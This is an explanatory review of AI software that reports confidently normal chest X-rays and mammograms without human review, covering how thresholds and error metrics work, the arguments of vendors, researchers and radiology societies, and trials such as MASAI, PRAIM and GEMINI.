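# Letting AI report confident normals in medical imaging without human review, and the findings this can miss

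## How software reports a case as normal without a human reader

In autonomous reporting of normal images, artificial intelligence (AI) software scores every case that a hospital or screening programme sends it, issues the final report on those it scores as most clearly normal, and passes the rest to a human reader, usually a radiologist. Nobody looks at the images the software reports as normal unless something later prompts a review. Other names for this arrangement in the literature are "rule-out" and "autonomous triage".

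Letting software report normal cases without a human reader appeals most where nearly every image is normal. US clinics produce about 40 million mammograms a year, according to *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), and more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. Two products already hold European certificates for reporting normal cases without a human reader: Oxipit's ChestLink, for chest X-rays, and mammography software from the Berlin company Vara. Researchers have also tested the approach on pathology slides and retinal photographs.

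### From image to report

In a Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) used a commercial product that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities, including lung nodules, fluid around the lung and collapsed lung. The product has no output for "normal", so the researchers calculated a normality score by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100. An X-ray whose highest score is 8 gets a normality score of 92.

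If an X-ray's abnormality score is below a set threshold, the software would automatically report it as normal. Any other X-ray would join the radiologist's list. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow for the United Kingdom in which the clinician who receives an automatic report can still ask a radiologist to look at the X-ray.

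Using the highest score sends a case to a human if even one finding is suspicious. A chest X-ray tool described in a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release does the same with 85 separate predictions. An abnormality outside the list has no score of its own, so the software may miss it. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that this is why the product in their study reported a case with a mass at the root of the left lung as normal, since it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest.

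*Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* describes a prostate MRI pathway that measures confidence by how closely several separately trained models agree when they score the same scan. If their disagreement exceeds a set threshold, a radiologist interprets the scan; otherwise, the software does.

The automated stream is the set of cases that the software reports as normal and no human reads. The automated share is the percentage of all cases in that stream, and it depends directly on the threshold. Schalekamp and colleagues tried two thresholds on 1,670 X-rays. At the cautious threshold, 314 X-rays (19%) entered the automated stream, and at the manufacturer's default, 753 (45%) did. The percentage also depends on which X-rays are counted. At the cautious threshold the software picked out 53% of the normal X-rays, but the saving was 15% of the workload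 once the researchers included the bedside, children's and incomplete X-rays that they had left out of the analysis.

A score of 5 out of 100 does not necessarily mean a 5% chance of disease. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, warn that scores reflect true likelihoods only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives match how often the finding is present. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran Mirai, an open-source model that scores a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 past mammograms. Of the 29,009 that scored above 0.20, 641 (2.2%) had cancer. If the scores had been true probabilities, more than 20% would have. An uncalibrated score can still rank cases usefully, and a threshold needs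 only the ranking. But users then have to learn from past cases what each threshold lets through, and this may no longer hold if a change in patients, equipment or software makes new cases differ from those used for validation, which is called distribution shift.

### Software that keeps a human reader on every case

Most imaging software on sale assists a clinician rather than reporting cases on its own. US device regulations in the eCFR (the electronic Code of Federal Regulations) describe several kinds. Some programs mark regions of an image that may be abnormal, and others also characterise what they find, for instance by how suspicious a lesion looks. In both cases a clinician interprets the image and makes the diagnosis.

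Triage software is closer to automated reporting because it also sorts whole cases by score. It moves urgent cases up the radiologist's list, so a brain scan with a suspected haemorrhage is read earlier. Under the US definition, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". If the software misses a haemorrhage, the patient waits longer but a radiologist still reads the scan, whereas in an automated stream the same error produces a normal report.

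Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently read each mammogram. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the work on examinations that are overwhelmingly negative. Software can replace one of the two readers, either for all women or only for those with low scores. The remaining radiologist still reads every mammogram and may find a cancer that the software scored low, which could not happen if the software reported low-scoring mammograms alone.

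### Deciding which reports were wrong

A study counts errors against a reference standard, which is the judgement or follow-up that it treats as the truth about each case. For their chest X-rays, Schalekamp and colleagues used the majority view of three radiologists, who could see the original report but no CT scans. Such a panel can be wrong. One of the four "urgent" findings that the software passed as normal at the cautious threshold was a nodule that earlier and later CT scans showed to be a harmless lymph node.

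Radiologists do not agree on what a normal chest X-ray is. Nash and colleagues note that "normal" may mean different things for a healthy young adult and an older patient with chronic lung disease, and that studies have defined it differently. With a loose definition, software can report more cases as normal, and fewer of those reports count as errors.

In breast screening, the reference standard is usually a biopsy or follow-up over time. Radiologists call back a small percentage of screened women for more tests. This recall rate was 3.2% in Norwegian data that Fan and colleagues reanalysed, and works out to 8.7% in the Californian data of Bernstein and colleagues. Women who are not recalled seldom have further examinations, so a cancer among them may be found only as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Studies that leave out interval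 cancers include only the cancers that radiologists found. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations by tomosynthesis, often called 3D mammography, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices. The proposed software triage would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers, a figure that excludes interval cancers.

Once each case has a true label, the standard measures can be calculated. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases called abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal cases called normal. The negative predictive value is the share of cases called normal that are truly normal. For the automated stream, the miss rate is the percentage of all abnormal cases that end up in it, and the residual rate is the number of abnormal cases per 1,000 cases in it.

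### A worked example with 100,000 mammograms

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 700 of their mammograms show cancer. The software clears 65,000 mammograms, an automated share of 65%, and 21 of these show cancer. The miss rate is 21 out of 700, or 3%, so the sensitivity is 97%. The residual rate is 21 out of 65,000, or 0.32 per 1,000. The other 64,979 cleared mammograms are normal, which gives a negative predictive value of 99.97%. Since 99,300 women have no cancer, the specificity is about 65%. The radiologists receive the remaining 35,000 mammograms, 679 of which show cancer.

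If software cleared 65,000 mammograms at random from 100,000 that included 700 cancers, about 455 cancers would go unread. The negative predictive value would still be 99.3%. Even if all 700 cancers were among the cleared mammograms, the value would be 98.9%.

| | Software | Random clearing | Every cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers among the 65,000 unread | 21 | 455 | 700 |
| Miss rate | 3% | 65% | 100% |
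| Residual rate per 1,000 | 0.32 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.97% | 99.3% | 98.9% |

The reason lies in the formula, which Fan and colleagues give in this form:

negative predictive value = Q ÷ (Q + L)

Here Q is the number of normal cases for every abnormal one, and L is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. A lower L means the test is better at clearing cases. L is 0 for a test that never misses an abnormal case and 1 for a test that assigns results at random. In the example, Q is about 142. The software has an L of 0.046, so its negative predictive value is 142 ÷ 142.046, or 99.97%. The random test's is 142 ÷ 143, or 99.3%. The two values are close because Q is so large. If half the mammograms showed cancer, Q would be 1, and the same tests would have negative predictive values of 96% and 50%.

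Published results show the same distortion. In the Dutch study, 71% of the X-rays had some abnormality, because most of the patients had come to hospital for a reason. At the cautious threshold, the software had a miss rate of 5% and a negative predictive value of only 81%. In the Californian simulation, fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, and a threshold of 0.20 gave a miss rate of 26% and a negative predictive value of 99.7%. Ranking the two systems by negative predictive value would therefore favour the Californian one, even though it missed about a quarter of the cancers.

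Negative predictive value makes any system look good where disease is rare, as it is in screening. The residual rate, which is the number of cancers per 1,000 women given an automatic normal report, holds the same information but makes differences easier to see. A rate of 7 per 1,000 is clearly about twenty times a rate of 0.32, while the equivalent predictive values, 99.3% and 99.97%, look almost the same. The residual rate is also the chance that a woman's automatic normal report is wrong. But it too falls when disease is rare. If only 32 women in 100,000 had cancer, reporting 65% of exams as normal at random would achieve a residual rate of 0.32 per 1,000 while leaving 65% of the cancers unread.

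The miss rate reveals that failure, but it can also mislead on its own. Clearing 3,000 of the original 100,000 mammograms at random would miss about 21 cancers, the same 3% miss rate as the software, while saving only a small fraction of the reading. The residual rate would reveal the problem, because it would be 7 per 1,000, no better than the rate among all the women screened. A study therefore has to report the miss rate, the residual rate and the automated share.

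### What a human reader would have caught

When software clears a scan that shows cancer, the patient is harmed only if a radiologist would have caught it, so counting every cancer the software clears overstates the harm. Bernstein and colleagues could separate the two groups because radiologists had already read every mammogram in their data. At the 0.20 threshold, Mirai would have cleared 85,220 mammograms, of which 223 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. The radiologists had not recalled 82 of those 223 women, so the harm from automation would have been the other 141 missed cancers. Of the 864 cancers in the whole set, Mirai would have missed 26%, compared with 17% (148) for the radiologists. The comparison was somewhat uneven because Mirai used only the flat images, while the radiologists also had tomosynthesis for some women.

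Automation may also change how well people read the remaining cases. Of the 148 cancers the radiologists missed, 66 were in mammograms that Mirai would have kept on their list. The radiologists might find some of these if the list were shorter and had a higher proportion of cancers. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that finding 30% of the 66 would reduce the net loss from 141 cancers to 121, but the 30% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. Nash and colleagues worry, however, that removing the easy normals would tire radiologists and make them less sure of what normal looks like.

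Most studies of past images assume that radiologists would have read the remaining cases exactly as they did before, which Fan and colleagues call consistent behaviour. Under that assumption, removing cases cannot add a detected cancer or a false alarm, so sensitivity cannot rise and specificity cannot fall. In one US dataset that Fan and colleagues examined, clearing 19.3% of mammograms lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. Because the assumption had already fixed the direction of both changes, only their size was a finding.

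A trial that compares the two methods in new patients avoids this assumption. Such a trial usually aims to show noninferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Nash and colleagues want any autonomous chest X-ray tool to be shown noninferior to the professional standard for human reporting. How much protection this gives patients depends heavily on the margin. In the example of 100,000 women, a margin of 0.2 missed cancers per 1,000 screened would allow 20 extra misses, nearly as many as the 21 cancers in the whole automated stream.

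## The arguments for and against leaving confident normals unread

People in the field disagree about what patients gain from automation and how many extra missed cancers a trial should tolerate, which depends partly on that gain. Some would let software report the clearest normals, while others want a person to read every image. A middle group would accept automation only with a safeguard, such as keeping one of two human readers, testing the software in each hospital first or having radiologists check a sample of its reports. These positions overlap, since most supporters of automation want some safeguards, and the two American radiology societies that opposed it in 2020 did so largely because they found the evidence too weak.

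### Automating the clear normals

Vara says about 97% of breast screening mammograms are normal and argues that there are too few radiologists for programmes to keep reading every mammogram twice. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* makes the same case for chest X-rays. Up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care may be normal, and Oxipit calls reporting these "a mundane task, which adds little clinical value". It estimates that its ChestLink software could take over up to 30% of a day's chest X-rays. Both companies sell software for this kind of reporting, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

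Hospital researchers in Córdoba, Spain, similarly argued after an early simulation that new strategies, potentially using AI, might be needed to keep screening cost-efficient. They cited the growing shortage of expert breast radiologists and the extra work that tomosynthesis brings, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

The team has since run a trial with 31,301 women. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that Transpara, software made by ScreenPoint Medical, rated about two thirds of the mammograms as low risk. The AI strategy counted these as normal without a human reading, and radiologists with AI support double-read the rest. Their workload fell by 63.6%. The team called the approach feasible but asked for more research on its legal and safety aspects. Four of the trial's five authors had controlled the data for an earlier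 paper from the same screening programme, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, where they stated that they were neither employees of ScreenPoint Medical nor consultants for it.

The AI strategy also found more cancers, 7.3 per 1,000 women compared with 6.3 under ordinary double reading. The gain must have come from the third of mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, because an unread mammogram cannot add to the number of cancers detected. A programme could give radiologists that support and still have someone read the low-risk mammograms.

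Louis Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen have made the case for letting AI report normal chest X-rays without human review. They tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,529 patients and found that it could have reported 120 normal ones by itself, or 7.8% of the total. Plesner argued in RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* that even a small automated share gives radiologists more time for complex cases. After a second study, Plesner raised the estimate to more than 20% in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). That study counted X-rays with only trivial findings as normal, which may partly explain the rise. Plesner told AuntMinnie in *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* that AI could take on the "tedious parts of the work", but wanted a trial in live use before hospitals adopted it widely.

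A shortage of radiologists keeps patients waiting for results. Nash and colleagues put the UK shortfall at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028. They cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Yao and Chae point out that breast screening is also under pressure because programmes are inviting wider age ranges. A patient with lung cancer may wait in the same queue as people with nothing wrong. If software reported the confident normals, healthy patients would get their results within minutes and the patient with cancer would move up the queue. Having a human read every image can therefore delay diagnoses, and a fair comparison has to count the harm from those delays as well as the cancers that software misses.

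Human readers also miss findings. In Plesner's second study, the original radiology reports had treated 158 of 1,231 abnormal X-rays (about 13%) as normal. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that double reading found only about 70% of cancers in German breast screening between 2011 and 2016.

Radiologists did not necessarily overlook the other 30%, since some tumours are invisible at screening or grow afterwards. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of Swiss women with interval cancers. They judged that the first readers had potentially missed 31% of these cancers, and found nothing abnormal in the other 69%. If the Swiss proportion held in Germany, radiologists there would have overlooked visible signs of about 9% of all cancers. This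 estimate is rough because it combines data from two countries and because reviewers' judgments depend on how much they know about the case.

Radiologists' errors lower the standard that software has to meet, but software still has to be shown to meet it. Radiologists and software can also miss different cancers. In the Californian simulation, radiologists had caught most of the cancers that the software would have cleared.

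### Keeping a person on every image

A patient with a normal image can still be ill. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray looks normal. A radiologist who has read the doctor's request can recommend the scan in the report. Software that scores only the image would give this patient the same report as a healthy 25-year-old.

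Oxipit accepts that radiologists know a patient's history and that its software analyzes only the X-ray. The company gives this as one reason for automating only normal reports, but the smoker's report is among the normal ones. Oxipit also writes that the software has to be sure "the patient is healthy without any doubt", which no chest X-ray can establish.

Plesner's second study supports part of this concern. The researchers set the threshold so that the software missed as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists had. A chest radiologist then graded how serious each miss was, without knowing whether the software or a person had made it. The software's misses were more serious on average. Plesner thinks this is probably because radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret findings, but the study did not test that explanation. Plesner proposes making software more sensitive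 than radiologists before letting it report alone. At stricter thresholds, the software made fewer critical misses than radiologists had in the original reports.

A stricter threshold helps if the image contains a faint sign of disease, but it cannot help a smoker whose disease doesn't show on the X-ray. That patient's outcome depends on the doctor who requested the X-ray. The doctor knows about the patient's cough and weight loss and may order a CT scan anyway, or may be reassured by the normal report and stop looking. Clinical context matters less in breast screening, where most women have no symptoms and the radiologist has less history to draw on.

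Software can also repeat one error across thousands of cases. A flaw affects similar images in every hospital that uses the same version, whereas a radiologist's blind spot affects only the patients whose images that person reads, and a colleague may not share it. The gap that apparently led the Dutch study's product to clear a mass at the root of the lung, for example, would exist wherever that product was in use. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a statement by seven European and North American societies, warned that widespread use of autonomous systems could increase "the risk of systemic errors with high consequence". Once someone had found a flaw, a single update could correct it everywhere, which is impossible with human habits.

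A repeated error is harder to find if nobody reads the images. When radiologists read every case, they can notice that the software keeps missing the same kind of tumour. In an automated stream, the error may be discovered only when a patient develops symptoms. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI that monitors software by comparing its output with radiologists' final reports. ACR (2025) described those reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the "primary clinical reference standard". Cases in an automated stream would have no radiologist's report to compare with the software's output.

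ACR and RSNA raised several of these objections in a joint letter to the FDA in 2020, after the agency held a workshop on AI in imaging. The chairs of the two societies, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, wrote that autonomous software "would pose a significant risk to patient safety". Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that they explicitly included software that identifies normal examinations in this warning. They pointed out that equipment and imaging methods vary widely between hospitals, and that nobody had a clear way to make sure software kept performing well. They argued that software that replaces physicians should be as safe and effective as physicians are, including in using context and noticing secondary findings, and they considered this "a long way off".

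Fleishon and Haffty asked the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wider use and had a documented record. Oakes (2020), in *Radiologists to FDA*, adds that they wanted developers to test software on varied data from many sites and to state on the label which equipment the validation covered. Better evidence and monitoring could meet these requirements. They even recommended one kind of autonomous software, which would look for undiagnosed conditions such as emphysema or osteoporosis in scans done for other reasons. If that software misses something, a radiologist still reads the scan.

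The societies' later statements are mostly about AI in general. RSNA (2026) opposed a proposal to exempt some radiology software from FDA review before sale, warning that AI failures "may be silent" and that software can perform much worse in a new setting. The proposal concerned software that assists radiologists or sorts their lists, but both warnings apply at least as strongly where no radiologist reads the image. A 2024 statement by several societies, announced by RSNA, includes ways to assess whether a tool is suitable "for possible autonomous function", so the societies did not rule out autonomy.

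The American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first practice guidance for imaging AI in 2026. It has also launched an accreditation programme that will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) has published a position statement specifically on autonomous AI. Its president, John Slavotinek, says in AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* that AI can free up specialists and end backlogs, but that the college wants its members to supervise it closely.

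Individual radiologists also have mixed views of the idea. Three American breast radiologists discussed Vara's certificate on *The Reading Room Podcast* (summarised in Hall, 2026). Amy Patel, who chairs ACR's advocacy network, did not think autonomous screening was "inherently a bad idea", but questioned whether the evidence and regulation were strong enough to remove a human reader. Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School saw AI as a way to increase radiologists' capacity without replacing them. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh was worried about pay. Many US breast radiologists are moving to pay based entirely on the volume of work they do, and screening mammograms account for much of that volume. Radiologists, like the software companies, therefore have a financial interest in this dispute.

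### Automating with safeguards

Nash and colleagues think certified software could soon report normal chest X-rays in the UK if the law changes and hospitals validate and monitor the software. They also suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the software handles.

Local testing has wide support as a safeguard. RSNA told the FDA that many radiology practices find AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients. ACR described a process of about three to six months in which some institutions run the software on past cases with known answers, then try it on a limited number of current patients before releasing it to everyone.

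The companies also promise safeguards. Oxipit says it starts with a hospital's past X-rays, then has staff check preliminary reports, and only then switches to autonomous reporting. Vara monitors changes in equipment, cancer detection and recall rates at each site. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every mammogram there. Both companies therefore accept that local checks are needed, and the disagreement is about whether such checks are good enough to replace a reader.

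A stronger safeguard is to have at least one person read every case. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes the MASAI trial, in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, compared with about 64% in Córdoba.

A programme with double reading can get half of the possible saving in readings without leaving any mammogram unread. Double reading of 100,000 mammograms takes 200,000 readings. Suppose software scores 70,000 of the mammograms as low risk. If one radiologist reads each of these and two read each of the rest, the total falls to 130,000 readings, a saving of 35%. If nobody reads the low-risk mammograms, the total falls to 60,000, a saving of 70%.

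This compromise is not available where only one radiologist reads each image, as is usual for chest X-rays and for mammograms in the United States, because keeping that reader saves no readings. Hospitals with only one reader per image have to rely on local testing and sample checks if they want to automate.

### Effects on radiologists and trainees

Supporters and critics disagree about how leaving confident normals unread would affect radiologists' work. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, expects radiologists to spend less time on normal mammograms and more on patients and difficult cases, which could help with staff shortages and burnout. Nash and colleagues fear that the complex or subtle cases left on the list could tire radiologists and lead to more errors. Berg also worries about days made up only of complex cases.

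Radiologists who became less sure of what normal looks like might call back more healthy people, or grow so used to abnormal images that they overlook something subtle. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, or putting some normal images back on the list.

How much the mix of images on the radiologists' list would change depends on the share that is automated and on how common disease is. In the example of 100,000 mammograms, cancers on the list rise from 7 to about 19 per 1,000, so about 98% of the mammograms radiologists read would still show no cancer. In Plesner's first study, removing the automated X-rays would have reduced the share of normal X-rays on the list from 28% to about 22%. In both cases, radiologists would still see normal images, but not the easiest ones.

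That could matter more for trainees, who have yet to learn the range of normal appearances. Nash and colleagues write that some radiologists consider recognising a normal image harder than spotting disease. They propose teaching from lists of selected normal cases, or having trainees write a second report on images the software has cleared. These second reports would also provide some check on the software, but they would use up part of the time it saves.

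Nash and colleagues present all these effects as possibilities and cite no measurements of them. In the Córdoba trial, radiologists who read only the higher-risk third of mammograms, with AI support, did not find fewer cancers overall. This is indirect evidence against a large and immediate loss of accuracy, though the AI support may have hidden a smaller one. The trial was paired, with each mammogram going through both strategies, so radiologists in the programme continued to read easy normals. It therefore could not show what happens after years without them, or how trainees would fare.

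### Questions of fact that divide the positions

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how many missed cancers would be acceptable in return for faster reports. The rest turns on questions that evidence could answer:

- **How many serious findings are in the automated stream, and how many of them would a radiologist have caught?** If radiologists would have missed nearly all of them too, the case for reading every image would rest mainly on clinical context.
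- **How often does a radiologist's knowledge of the patient change what happens after a normal-looking image?** Studies that only compare software with a reference standard for the image cannot answer this. The answer may also differ between patients with symptoms and people attending screening.
- **Does the miss rate stay the same in other hospitals and over time?** ACR and RSNA doubted this in 2020, and Vara says its monitoring can detect when performance changes.
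- **If software began to miss one kind of tumour everywhere, how soon would anyone notice?** The harm from a repeated error depends on how many patients receive a wrong report before someone stops it.
- **How many working hours would automation save, beyond what keeping one reader already saves?** Clear normals are probably quicker to read than difficult cases, so automating 60% of readings may save less than 60% of the time. Checking samples and teaching trainees would reduce the saving further.
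- **Do patients with disease get a diagnosis sooner?** Supporters assume that radiologists will use the time saved on harder cases, but a hospital could also use it to cut staff or take on more scans.
- **Do radiologists read better or worse once the easy normals are gone?** A useful study would follow their missed cancers and recall rates for long enough to show any gradual change, and would track trainees separately.

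## Keeping one human reader for low-risk mammograms

The evidence for using software to replace only one of the two radiologists in double reading is stronger than the evidence for full automation, and includes a large randomised trial. Researchers have tried this in two ways. In one, the software scores the mammogram first, and the score determines whether one or two radiologists read it. In the other, a radiologist reads the mammogram first, and the software replaces the second radiologist if neither the first radiologist nor the software flags the woman for recall.

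### MASAI: one reader for low scores, two for high scores

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading, and analysed 105,915 of them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Transpara, the product later used in the Córdoba trial, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, on a scale designed to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

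The researchers let radiologists see the score as they read. They hoped radiologists would miss fewer cancers among high-scoring images, where cancer is more common, and raise fewer false alarms among low-scoring ones. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to switch the marks on only after reading the images without them.

Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, in the control group. The number of false alarms was nearly the same (772 and 765).

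Higher detection does not prove that single reading is safe, because extra cancers found among high-scoring images could offset cancers missed among low-scoring ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval was just below 1.20, the limit set by the trial's 20% noninferiority margin.

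The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The Lancet's press release, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents the 12% reduction as a finding. That is a difference of 11 cancers (82 compared with 93), which chance could easily produce.

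A 20% margin is also wide compared with the number of cancers that full automation might miss. At the control group's rate, it would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, more than all 21 cancers in the automated stream of the earlier example.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional tumours would probably have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused harm. Finding harmless tumours is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome. It is somewhat reassuring that each group had only three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that often stays harmless.

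Detection generally rose in the AI group, but not for invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 cases in the AI group and 40 in the control group, a difference that may be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software tends to give these tumours low scores, but an earlier study of past images did not support that explanation. If the software did score them low, the single reader would be these patients' only protection, and full automation would remove that reader.

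### PRAIM: what radiologists found in mammograms tagged normal

In PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the results can show how many cancers they found among images that the software classified as normal. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women screened at 12 sites and analysed 461,818 of them after removing cancelled and incomplete records.

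Vara's software put a "normal" tag on the examinations it scored as least suspicious, about 57% of the total. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had an alert called the safety net, which appeared only after the radiologist had read the images and judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then keep or change the decision.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because for more than half of the women only one of the two radiologists used the software. The other read independently and may already have found some of the 204 cancers.

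The reported detection rates, 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, were adjusted because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer. Some used it for the examinations tagged normal, then returned to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked a zoom function at first. This moved cancers into the group read without the software. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

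To correct for this, the researchers replaced their planned analysis. They estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the software on an examination with a given tag, and gave the most weight to examinations about as likely to be read with the software as without it. The adjusted increase was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). When they tried the method on a comparison where the software could not have made a difference, the apparent effect was 0.8%, which supports the correction, although more than half of the reported increase depends on that correction.

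The count of cancers among examinations tagged normal needs no such adjustment:

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Comparison group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 | 262,055 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 | 3,067 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Human readers found 45 cancers among the examinations that the software had tagged normal, or about one in every 5,800. These were 1.6% of all cancers detected in the study. With two readings per examination, radiologists made about 11,600 readings for each cancer they found. That would take roughly 126 hours at the average of 39 seconds that Eisemann and colleagues measured for these examinations in the AI group. There were also 68 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about 7 in the study as a whole.

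The radiologists must have missed some cancers in these images too, and data on interval cancers were not yet available. The rate of missed cancers if AI read these images alone would therefore be higher than 0.17 per 1,000. But the 45 cancers the radiologists found are the better measure of what human reading added.

That measure may be too low if the tags made radiologists less attentive. Radiologists using the software found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged normal, compared with 0.23 in the other group. Sánchez describes evidence from smaller studies that readers' accuracy falls sharply when AI misses a cancer. But radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags, 12.3 per 1,000 compared with 10.8, which would be unlikely if they were reading carelessly. There were few cancers, and radiologists' choice of viewer may have affected both groups.

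Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and the recall rate 15.0% lower. But the comparison group had no safety net, and the gain must have come from examinations that radiologists still read, as in the Córdoba trial. Within the AI group, leaving the tagged examinations unread would have missed 20 of 1,679 cancers and avoided 1,905 recalls, nearly all false alarms.

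Software tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others, so leaving the tagged examinations unread would save about 46% of reading time. Having one radiologist read them instead of two would save about 23%.

Vara cites PRAIM as the main evidence for the certificate that lets its AI report normal mammograms without human review. But radiologists read every image in that study, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out.

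### Replacing only the second radiologist

In the French screening programme, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has judged negative. Benoît Mesurolle and colleagues tested whether software could reduce this work, using 55,589 past mammograms from 42,419 women. The software classified 76.6% as low risk. Skipping the second reading for these would cut second readings by about 77% and total readings by roughly 38%.

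In *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, Murphy reports that 183 additional recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes these recalls to the software, but the software seems unlikely to have recalled a woman whose mammogram it classified as low risk. The recalls more likely came from the second radiologists. If so, they found one cancer in about 42,600 low-risk mammograms, or 0.02 per 1,000.

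In PRAIM, two radiologists together found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged normal, about seven times the rate found by the second reading in the French study. The countries, software and thresholds differ, so the ratio is very rough. But a gap in this direction is expected, because the first radiologist finds most of the visible cancers and the second can add only the rest. The French result suggests that a second reading of low-risk mammograms adds very little. It does not measure the value of the first reading, which all of these women had already received.

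*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study in north-east Scotland, which compared 17 ways of using a product called Mia in screening 10,889 women. All the women had ordinary double reading, and the readers could not see the software's results. In the only workflow that ran live, senior readers looked again at mammograms when the software recommended a recall and the human readers had decided against one. They reviewed 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

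The researchers used the recorded opinions to simulate the other workflows. Their main workflow combined the live extra review with a rule that the software replaced the second reader whenever its result and the first reader's opinion were both against a recall. Cancer detection would rise by 10.4%, or about 1 more cancer per 1,000 women, and the recall rate would stay about the same. The number of readings would fall by 31% if one person did each extra review, but by 25% with two people or 19% with three, as in the study. Using the replacement rule without the extra review would have saved 37% of readings and missed none of the 106 cancers that double reading had found.

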